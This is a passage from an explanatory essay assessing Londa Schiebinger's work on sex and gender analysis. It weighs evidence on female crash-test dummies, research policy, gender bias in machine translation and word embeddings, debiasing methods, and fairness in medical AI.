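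Craig and colleagues ran 150 models, one for each pairing of an injury with a type of crash. Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 of them, and men in none. Chance alone would produce seven or eight significant results, split between the sexes, so the pattern is real. However, the models overlap, and the team filled in missing data for about 68 percent of occupants. The pattern is strongest for injuries to the arms and legs. It is less certain whether women are also more likely to suffer serious injuries in otherwise similar crashes. Brumbelow and Jermakian's estimate of 0.98 has an interval of 0.56 to 1.7, which is consistent with a large difference in either direction.

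Schiebinger has been less careful with these numbers than the researchers. In *What Role Does Diversity Play in Successful Science?*, a June 2026 article for the German academic magazine *Forschung & Lehre*, she wrote that belted women were 47 percent more likely "to be injured", leaving out "severely". She also wrote, without giving a source, that women's risk was 22.1 percent higher for head injuries, 44.7 percent for the neck, 26.4 percent for the chest and 38.5 percent for the abdomen. Craig and colleagues did find significantly higher odds of moderate or worse head injury for women in frontal crashes. The differences for the neck, chest and abdomen were not significant, according to NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026). The same report to Congress puts women's extra risk of death at 18.3 percent in cars of model years 1960 to 2009 and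 6.3 percent in those of 2010 to 2020, so carmakers had narrowed the gap between women and men without a dummy of an average woman.

Such a dummy may still help with injuries that people survive. Astrid Linder, an engineer at the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, helped develop EvaRID, a computer model of an average woman in a rear impact, and later physical dummies. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) tested average male and female dummies at 16 km/h in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. In real crashes, the two seats had protected men's and women's necks differently. The dummies' movements differed noticeably, so a test with one could not replace a test with the other. The evidence is limited to two seats at one low speed, but this is the comparison the case study calls for.

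The case study also covers pregnancy. The lap belt rides up over the belly on many pregnant women. In a crash, a belt in that position puts three or four times as much force on the abdomen as one worn below the uterus. Volvo built a virtual crash-test dummy representing a woman 36 weeks pregnant in 2002, but neither American nor European safety tests require a pregnant dummy.

Stanford University's *Inclusive Crash Test Dummies* says the case study featured in a congressional effort to put better female dummies into new-car tests. The case study may have helped that campaign, but NHTSA's research began before Schiebinger launched her project. A House committee complained in 2021 that the agency had been developing advanced dummies for almost fifteen years. In November 2025 the government released the design of a new female dummy, THOR-05F, whose shape and movement are based on data on female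 bodies. It again represents a small woman, not an average one. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that the dummy was not expected in new-car safety tests until 2027 or 2028.

### Can sex mislead as a variable?

If a study had recorded only the sex of drivers, the whole injury gap would have seemed to come from women's bodies, when some of it comes from the cars they drive. Sarah Richardson, a Harvard historian and philosopher of science, has raised this kind of objection to making sex a standard variable in laboratory research. She does not oppose the project, and in the Centennial Medal citation she calls Schiebinger "a cherished mentor of mine". But she and other critics argue that a difference between male and female mice may not carry over to people, and that a difference between men and women may come from body size, work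 or medical care. Comparing the sexes in every experiment will also produce some differences by chance.

Schiebinger's five steps partly answer this objection by requiring researchers to consider overlap and related factors and to publish null results. The journal *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, which she cites approvingly, warns authors that comparisons they add afterwards may be too small to detect a real difference, or so numerous that they produce false ones. The objection has more force against funders' rules, because an official can easily check that a laboratory bought female mice, but not that its researchers thought about what the comparison would mean.

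### Do women scientists ask different questions?

Schiebinger, Mathias Nielsen and others published a study of 1.5 million medical papers in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2017. Papers that analyzed sex or gender had a larger share of women authors, even after the researchers adjusted for country, disease and research area. Women may choose subjects where this analysis is more common, and adjusting for disease only partly accounts for that, because two people who study heart disease can choose very different questions. Women may also join teams that already analyze sex, and hospitals that encourage this analysis may also hire more women. Following the same teams before and after women joined would be a better test of cause.

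Schiebinger told Opitz-Belakhal and Ruppel that the study linked the growing number of women in academic medicine to "enhancing excellence in research". The study supports less than that, because the team counted papers that analyzed sex or gender, and that count doesn't measure the quality of the research.

Schiebinger and her colleagues later studied her own discipline, history, using American dissertations from 1980 to 2015 and selected journals going back to 1950. It was mainly women who developed women's history and the histories of the body and consumption, while men and women gave equal attention to historiography and the history of Africa. The researchers could track how topics changed as women entered history departments. But the women's movement was growing at the same time, and it could have interested historians already there in these topics. The same overlap had made the case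 of primatology hard to interpret in *Has Feminism Changed Science?*.

In 2026 Schiebinger was cautious about what diversity does for research. She wrote that diverse teams may do better "under the right conditions" and need careful management, including a good working climate and little hierarchy. She also wrote that the collective intelligence of diverse groups exceeds the sum of their members' IQs. This claim is hard to make sense of, because an IQ score is a person's standing relative to the rest of the population, and the sum of several scores does not measure anything.

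### Beyond sex and gender

In a 2019 *Nature* review, "Sex and gender analysis improves science and engineering", Schiebinger, Cara Tannenbaum, Robert Ellis, Friederike Eyssel and James Zou argued that such analysis makes results more reproducible and can lead to discoveries well outside medicine. For example, if male and female marine animals respond differently to a warming sea, a model that ignores sex may mispredict the future population.

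Schiebinger exempts theoretical physics and pure mathematics from sex and gender analysis because, as she put it in 2026, black holes have no sex or gender. Other fields are harder to judge. The European Commission listed organic chemistry among some 130 fields that could benefit, but the chemist Joan Mason's question about how to feminize the periodic table still applies there. The usual solution is to require the analysis "where relevant", which leaves researchers to decide when it is.

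In 2025 Nielsen, Schiebinger and ten others extended the approach to intersectional analysis, again in *Nature*. Social scientists and public health researchers already used it, and the group wanted to show natural scientists and engineers how to do it with numbers. They distinguish three levels:

- Socio-political dimensions are the categories that put people at an advantage or disadvantage, such as sex, ethnicity, class, caste and religion.
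- Contextual domains are large systems such as law, health care and education, which affect what those categories mean for a person's life.
- Environmental conditions are matters such as air and water quality, which vary from one community to the next.

In a study of asthma, the first level would cover who the patients are, the second whether they can see a doctor, and the third what they breathe. A study that covered only the first level might lead researchers to attribute the effects of living beside a motorway to ethnicity.

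The practical difficulty is that groups get small quickly as researchers combine factors. Gendered Innovations' 2021 design cards for industry list twelve factors. If each had only two values, there would be 4,096 combinations. Schiebinger accepts that no team can study them all, and asks only that researchers choose their factors deliberately. The choice also depends on the country. She notes that Germans would not ask about race as Americans understand it, though a German company with customers worldwide may still need to consider skin tone.

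### Funders and journals

The best-documented policy change is at the European Commission. Since 2003, before Schiebinger coined the term "Gendered Innovations", the Commission had supported "questioning systematically whether, and in what sense, sex and gender are relevant" to projects. It went further in Horizon 2020, its research program from 2014 to 2020. On the application form, it asked researchers to describe, where relevant, how they took sex or gender analysis into account, and it let them charge training in the subject to their grants. Schiebinger told Mètode that her project provided evidence and background while officials were setting this policy. This is her own account, but it is plausible because the Commission had been supporting the project for three years when the program began.

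Elsewhere her influence is harder to separate from other people's. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required women and minorities in late-stage clinical trials since 1993, and in 2014 it announced that applicants would have to report how they planned to balance male and female cells and animals. The Gates Foundation has asked about gender in agricultural research since 2008, and Canada's health research institutes have asked about it in health research since 2010. The American Physiological Society's fourteen journals began requiring authors to report and analyze sex in 2012. By 2018 Schiebinger could also list *The Lancet* and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors among those with such policies.

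These rules show what funders and editors ask for, but not whether researchers do it. An applicant can write that sex is not relevant, or promise a comparison and never publish it. Figures on the project's reach are even weaker evidence of changes in research. The medal citation credits the website with more than 2.5 million users in 185 countries, but that doesn't show how many of them redesigned an experiment. It also counts over 225 workshop participants since 2009, whereas Mètode mentions more than 600 in 2015 alone, so the two sources must be counting different things.

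### The charge of ideology

In 2018, Schiebinger said of gender analysis, "There is no turning back." On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to recognize only two sexes and to stop funding what it calls "gender ideology". In the following months, the NIH cancelled grants on subjects such as transgender health, and researchers challenged the cancellations in court.

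The Trump administration still welcomed comparisons of male and female bodies. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* (2025) presented the new crash-test dummy as an application of the same order, and Duffy declared at the time that "there are only two sexes". When NHTSA published its injury study two months later, it again cited the results in support of the administration's dummy.

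This complicates the answer Schiebinger gave in *Forschung & Lehre* that June, when the magazine asked what she would say to someone who called gender studies an ideology without empirical evidence. She began with car crashes: "These risks are real – nothing ideological about them." Women's higher odds of some injuries are indeed an empirical finding. But that finding is about sex, and officials who reject gender as an ideology accept it too, so it can't be used to defend the study of gender.

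She argued that assumptions about gender also affect crash testing. In frontal tests, the small female dummy usually sits in the passenger seat, "as if women don't drive", so engineers learn little about how a steering wheel affects a woman's body. That assumption is inferred from the seating, and the case study says only that testers are "apparently" assuming that small people don't drive. She also asked whether robots should imitate gender stereotypes, but said that this still needed systematic research.

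Schiebinger discussed transport planning in her interview with Mètode. Planners traditionally sort journeys into eight categories, such as work, education, shopping and leisure, and none covers caring for other people. Someone who takes a child to daycare on the way to work, then stops for groceries and collects the child again, makes a chain of short trips instead of one journey out and back. Women have traditionally made more of these trips, but the pattern comes from the care work, and a father who does the same work travels the same way. This is a claim about gender in Schiebinger's sense, and planners can test it by adding a care category to their next survey.

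## How did a historian come to work on AI, and what did she and James Zou argue?

Spanish newspapers interviewed Schiebinger in Madrid around 2012. When she ran the articles through Google Translate, the translations repeatedly referred to her as "he". In the summer of 2012 she invited Google and several specialists in language processing to a Gendered Innovations workshop at Harvard and described the problem. She wrote in 2014 that they listened for about twenty minutes and then said, "We can fix that!" Machine translation became one of the project's case studies and led her to work on AI.

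Spanish usually leaves out the subject of a verb, so *dijo* can mean "he said", "she said" or "it said", but English needs a pronoun. Schiebinger explained that the program had learned from text in which "he said" was more common than "she said", so "he" was more likely to be right. That explains why the program guessed "he", but not why it had to guess when the articles had named her.

### Did Google fix it?

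In her own accounts, Schiebinger never quite says whether Google corrected the bias. In 2014 she wrote that the problem was complicated and that the search for solutions was under way. In 2016 she told Mètode that people at Google had had "no idea" about the bias and that the fix was "still coming". Arantes (2019), in *Gender and sex analysis opens up new horizons for research and innovation*, reported a talk in São Paulo in which she recalled that Google's engineers had quickly agreed to make the correction. The article also describes correcting an algorithm as easy, but that is the reporter's paraphrase, and the engineers' agreement doesn't show that they made the correction.

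By then Google had made a different change, which Kuczmarski (2018) announced in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*. In December 2018 the Google Translate website began to offer both feminine and masculine translations for some single words, such as "surgeon", and for sentences translated from Turkish into English. Having both is useful when a word has no context, but someone reading a newspaper article about a woman needs the translation to use the right pronoun.

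In 2021, Google addressed the kind of translation error Schiebinger had described. Stella (2021), in *A Dataset for Studying Gender Bias in Translation*, gave the example of a Spanish text that names Marie Curie in its first sentence and says in the second, without a subject, that she received the Nobel Prize. The older system translated each sentence separately, so it could not use the name in the second and produced "He received the Nobel Prize". Google reported that models using the surrounding sentences as well made 67 percent fewer gender errors on a set of Wikipedia biographies.

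A couple of years after Google's 2018 feature, an experiment by the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*, revealed a different cause. He translated 11 occupations between German, Italian, Polish, Spanish and French. Of 440 translations, 182 were wrong, and most of the errors changed the person from a woman to a man. Google told him that it often lacked enough bilingual text for these language pairs, so it translated through English, where a word like "nurse" doesn't show gender.

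In *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (2025), Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues asked whether anyone had kept the promise made at Schiebinger's workshop. They reviewed 133 papers, 51 of which proposed a remedy, and concluded that no remedy was clearly best and that there was no simple technical fix. In February 2025 they gave Google Translate and its competitor DeepL two Finnish sentences with the pronoun *hän*, which can mean "he" or "she". Both translated them as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

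Translation systems still tend to choose the masculine when the original leaves gender open. Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, tested translation into English from six languages without gendered pronouns, using sentences such as "Sally and Adam are rivals", followed by a statement that one of them runs faster. On sentences that invited a stereotype, Google Translate used "he" 75 percent of the time and "she" 19 percent. When the context made the gender clear, it used "he" 85 percent of the time even though the correct answers were almost evenly split, so it was making mistakes as well as biased guesses. Zahraei and Emami retrained a smaller open model, which then avoided gender in 93 percent of the stereotype-prone sentences, but it used wording like "One runs faster", and its ordinary translations got slightly worse.

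Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, translated Basque sentences about occupations into Spanish and French with a range of systems, including Google Translate, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All of the systems favored masculine forms. Housekeepers in the Basque Country are 96.5 percent women, yet the systems used masculine forms for them more than twenty times as often as the employment figures would predict. This comparison may overstate the bias somewhat, because Spanish and French also use the masculine as the general form, so a masculine word for a housekeeper does not always mean a man.

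When the original reveals a person's gender, results vary with the system and the language. In *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini got the gender right 95.8 percent of the time from German into Spanish but only 55.4 percent into Russian. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues used a stricter test for English into Italian. They wrote two versions of a sentence about someone such as a librarian, changing only "he" to "she", and a model passed only if it got both right. A small general model passed 13.1 percent of the time. A version trained further on translation text did no better, but one also trained to follow translation instructions passed 36.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose from 23.3 to 52.0 percent for women but fell from 80.8 to 72.9 percent for men.

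So Google has reduced the error that Schiebinger met, getting a person's gender wrong when the text indicates it. But systems have continued to guess "he" when the text doesn't indicate gender, through several generations of technology. The newest models in these tests date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

### The feedback loop

Schiebinger also argued that such errors lead to more errors of the same kind. Suppose that a body of text contains 200 uses of "he" and 100 of "she", a ratio of 2:1. A program then translates 300 more sentences, a third of them about women, and uses "he" in every one. If people publish these translations, the text has 500 uses of "he" and 100 of "she", a ratio of 5:1. Correct translations would have kept the ratio at 2:1. The next program trained on this text is then more likely to use "he" by default.

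The real ratio in English had been moving the other way, from about 4:1 in the 1960s to 2:1 after 2000, which Schiebinger connected with the women's movement. "With one algorithm, Google wiped out 40 years of revolution in language," she said in São Paulo, according to Arantes. This claim goes well beyond her evidence, because the ratios come from Google's counts of words in books, and she gave no count of pronouns on the web before and after Google Translate. The loop is possible, but its effect depends on how many uncorrected translations people publish and how many of them end up in training data.

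### A century of stereotypes in word embeddings

James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who works mainly on biomedical data, had come to the problem through *word embedding*, a method that represents each word as a point in space, with words used in similar ways close together. The step from "England" to "London" runs parallel to the step from "France" to "Paris", so a program can complete analogies by adding and subtracting positions. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi, Zou and three others reported that an embedding trained on news articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Schiebinger was not a co-author, but she and Zou later cited the result.

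Bolukbasi and his co-authors wanted to remove such associations, but Schiebinger and Zou, with Nikhil Garg and the linguist Dan Jurafsky, used them as historical evidence. Their study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018. The figures here come from the preprint, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*. They used nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, that Jurafsky and two other researchers had already trained on Google Books and a collection of historical American English. For the present, they used an embedding trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. They also trained their own on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005.

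To measure bias, they averaged the positions of words for men ("he", "him" and so on) into one point and those of words for women into another. They then took the distance from an occupation to each point:

bias = distance to the men's point − distance to the women's point

If "nurse" lay 1.10 from the men's point and 1.00 from the women's, its score would be +0.10, which indicates an association with women. A negative score indicates an association with men. They averaged the scores of all the words in a list.

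They checked the scores against the US census. In the Google News embedding, the share of women in an occupation accounted for about 46 percent of the variation in bias, and occupations with equal numbers of men and women scored close to zero. The relationship also held in each decade and barely changed over time, so a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12 percent female whichever decade the text came from. This consistency is the best reason to trust the method for the past, because 1910 and 1990 can't be compared using scores that mean different things in each year.

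However, the embeddings reflected more than employment. Garg and colleagues had online workers' ratings of how strongly people associate each occupation with men or women. When they put these ratings and the census figures into the same regression, only the ratings still predicted the bias. Text seems to record what people think a nurse or an engineer is like, and the actual workforce matters largely because it influences those ideas.

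There is no census data for adjectives, so they compared their scores with surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people had rated 230 adjectives as masculine or feminine. The scores and ratings agreed reasonably well. Words for intelligence, such as "logical", became more associated with women over the century, especially after the 1960s, while words for appearance showed no clear trend. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but had dropped out of the top hundred by 1990. Scores for single words are unreliable, though, and in the Google News embedding "hysterical" was still more feminine than "emotional".

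They measured ethnicity through surnames. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous" in 1910, and "inhibited" and "sensitive" in 1990. The method could not cover Black Americans, because their surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans. That is a serious gap in a history of American stereotypes. The method also measured gender and ethnicity separately, so it does not show how people wrote about Asian women, which is the kind of question intersectional analysis is meant to address.

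The overall pattern of adjectives changed sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, and Garg and colleagues linked this to the women's movement. The timing fits, but much else changed in those years, and they described the work as exploratory, not as proof of cause. They also warned that published text in 1910 may not reflect what most people thought. A historian would add that it came from people with access to a publisher. Embeddings are therefore best used to find patterns that someone then investigates by reading the texts.

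Schiebinger, Zou and Jurafsky worked together again on the 2022 study of history dissertations, with Stephan Risi, Mathias Nielsen and four others. They used topic modeling, in which a program sorts documents by words that tend to occur together, so that "birth", "midwife" and "body" might form one topic. This let them trace subjects across far more dissertations than anyone could read. They found that men later moved into fields that women had pioneered, such as the history of sexuality, and changed them. Counting topics by the author's gender at a single date would not have shown this shift.

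### The case for redesigning AI

In a July 2018 comment in *Nature*, Zou and Schiebinger used the translation example and the embeddings in a general argument about where bias comes from. They began with *training data*, the examples from which a machine-learning system learns patterns. They complained that computer scientists got credit for better algorithms and gave little attention to data collection. More than 45 percent of ImageNet, a set of 14 million labeled pictures widely used in computer vision, came from the United States, which has 4 percent of the world's population. China and India together supplied 3 percent. Other researchers had found that image programs labeled a picture of an American bride in white "bride" and "wedding", but labeled a picture of a North Indian bride "performance art" and "costume".

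Zou and Schiebinger's medical example was more worrying. A team had used 129,450 images to train a program to recognize skin cancer. Fewer than 5 percent of the images showed dark skin, and the team had not tested the program on dark-skinned people. Zou and Schiebinger argued that nobody could know whether it worked for such patients, but they did not claim that it failed.

Their second criticism was of the goal that engineers set, which is typically to get as many answers right as possible overall. Suppose that 900 people in a data set belong to one group and 100 to another. A program that is right for 95 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second scores 91.5 percent overall. One that is right for 90 percent of both groups scores 90 percent, so training favors the first program. Engineers won't see the problem in testing if the test data are a random sample of the same collection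 and they look only at the total.

Zou and Schiebinger proposed several remedies:

- Whoever publishes a data set should label it with how they collected it and, if it describes people, with their geography, gender and ethnicity. Conferences and journals should ask for this, as *Nature* already did for some genetic data.
- Engineers can add fairness constraints, for instance that accuracy must be similar across groups. In the example above, this would select the second program, at a cost of 1.5 points in overall accuracy.
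- They can run an *AI audit*, in which a second algorithm probes a model and its data for bias. The search for gender analogies in word embeddings was their example.

To check that a program meets a constraint to treat groups equally, its designers need accurate records of people's gender and ethnicity. They also have to decide in advance which biases to prevent. The data labels have had limited success with large language models, where they would now matter most. Manna and colleagues noted in 2026 that developers train these models on largely uncurated text and disclose little about what it contains.

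In their comment, Zou and Schiebinger also asked whether data should represent the world as it is or as many people would like it to be, and who should choose. Recent translation tests show that the answer can change a program's score. Murillo and colleagues compared translations with employment statistics, so a program that made 96.5 percent of Basque housekeepers feminine would score perfectly. Zahraei and Emami counted any guess about gender as an error where the text gave no clue, so the same program would fail every time. Zou and Schiebinger left the choice open. They wanted engineers to work it out with social scientists and specialists in law, medicine and the humanities, and wanted students to start on such questions as undergraduates. Both were involved in Stanford's Human-Centered AI initiative, which was meant to bring these fields together and became an institute in 2019.

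### Trouble with analogies and debiasing

The "homemaker" analogy became famous, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Malvina Nissim, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot pointed out in 2020 that the usual analogy programs are not allowed to return a word from the question. For "man is to doctor as woman is to", such a program excludes "doctor", even if that is the closest word, and returns the next closest, often "nurse". Without the restriction, the result is often "doctor". Bolukbasi and his co-authors searched for pairs of words in a different way, but their method also ruled out pairing a word with itself. Nissim and her colleagues argued that analogies are not a good way to measure bias in embeddings, but did not deny that the bias exists. Their criticism doesn't apply to the distances that Garg and colleagues used, since those do not exclude any word.

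In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg raised a bigger problem for the remedy. Bolukbasi and his co-authors had found the direction in space that runs from "he" to "she" and removed it from words that should be neutral, so that "nurse" was equally far from both. Zou and Schiebinger recommended this kind of correction in *Nature*. Gonen and Goldberg took the thousand words that had been most strongly associated with men or women and used a program to sort the corrected versions into two groups by position alone. The groups matched the original division for more than 90 percent of the words. "Nurse" still lay near "receptionist" and "hairdresser", even though it no longer leaned toward "she".

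This is also a problem for AI audits, which can find only the kinds of bias their designers thought to look for. An audit that measures only the distance to "he" and "she" would pass the corrected embedding, because the correction removed the bias it measures.

Developers have since moved to large language models, in which the representation of a word changes with the sentence around it, so "nurse" no longer has a single position to correct. Researchers now mostly examine what the models write. In August 2026, for example, University of Washington researchers found that AI models writing children's stories about animals left out female characters almost entirely, according to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026). A model writing an English story about a bear can choose either "he" or "she", so a Spanish verb or a bilingual dictionary can't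 explain its choice.

### Medicine and robots

In 2021, Zou and Schiebinger returned to medical AI in the journal *EBioMedicine*, arguing that better data alone would not be enough because bias can also enter when researchers choose what a program should predict and when they evaluate it. A hospital that used past spending to predict who needs care, for instance, would underestimate the needs of people who had never been able to afford it. Zou and Schiebinger recommended collecting more diverse data and monitoring AI systems in the short term, and changing funding, publishing and education in the longer term. Zou also co-wrote the 2019 and 2025 *Nature* articles on sex, gender and intersectional analysis.

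In June 2026, Schiebinger turned to machines that people might treat as men or women. She asked whether patients would be more willing to take their medicine or do their exercises if the care robot prompting them seemed female, and whether customers would prefer a chatbot with a gender and buy more. She thought that using stereotypes in this way might make the technology more acceptable but might also reinforce them. Only about 11 percent of nurses worldwide are men, and she asked whether female nursing robots would keep even more men out of a good profession.

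She did not say which answers she expected. A trial lasting a few months could show whether patients take more of their pills. It would take decades to learn whether boys who grow up around female nursing robots are less likely to become nurses, and manufacturers would have chosen their designs long before then.
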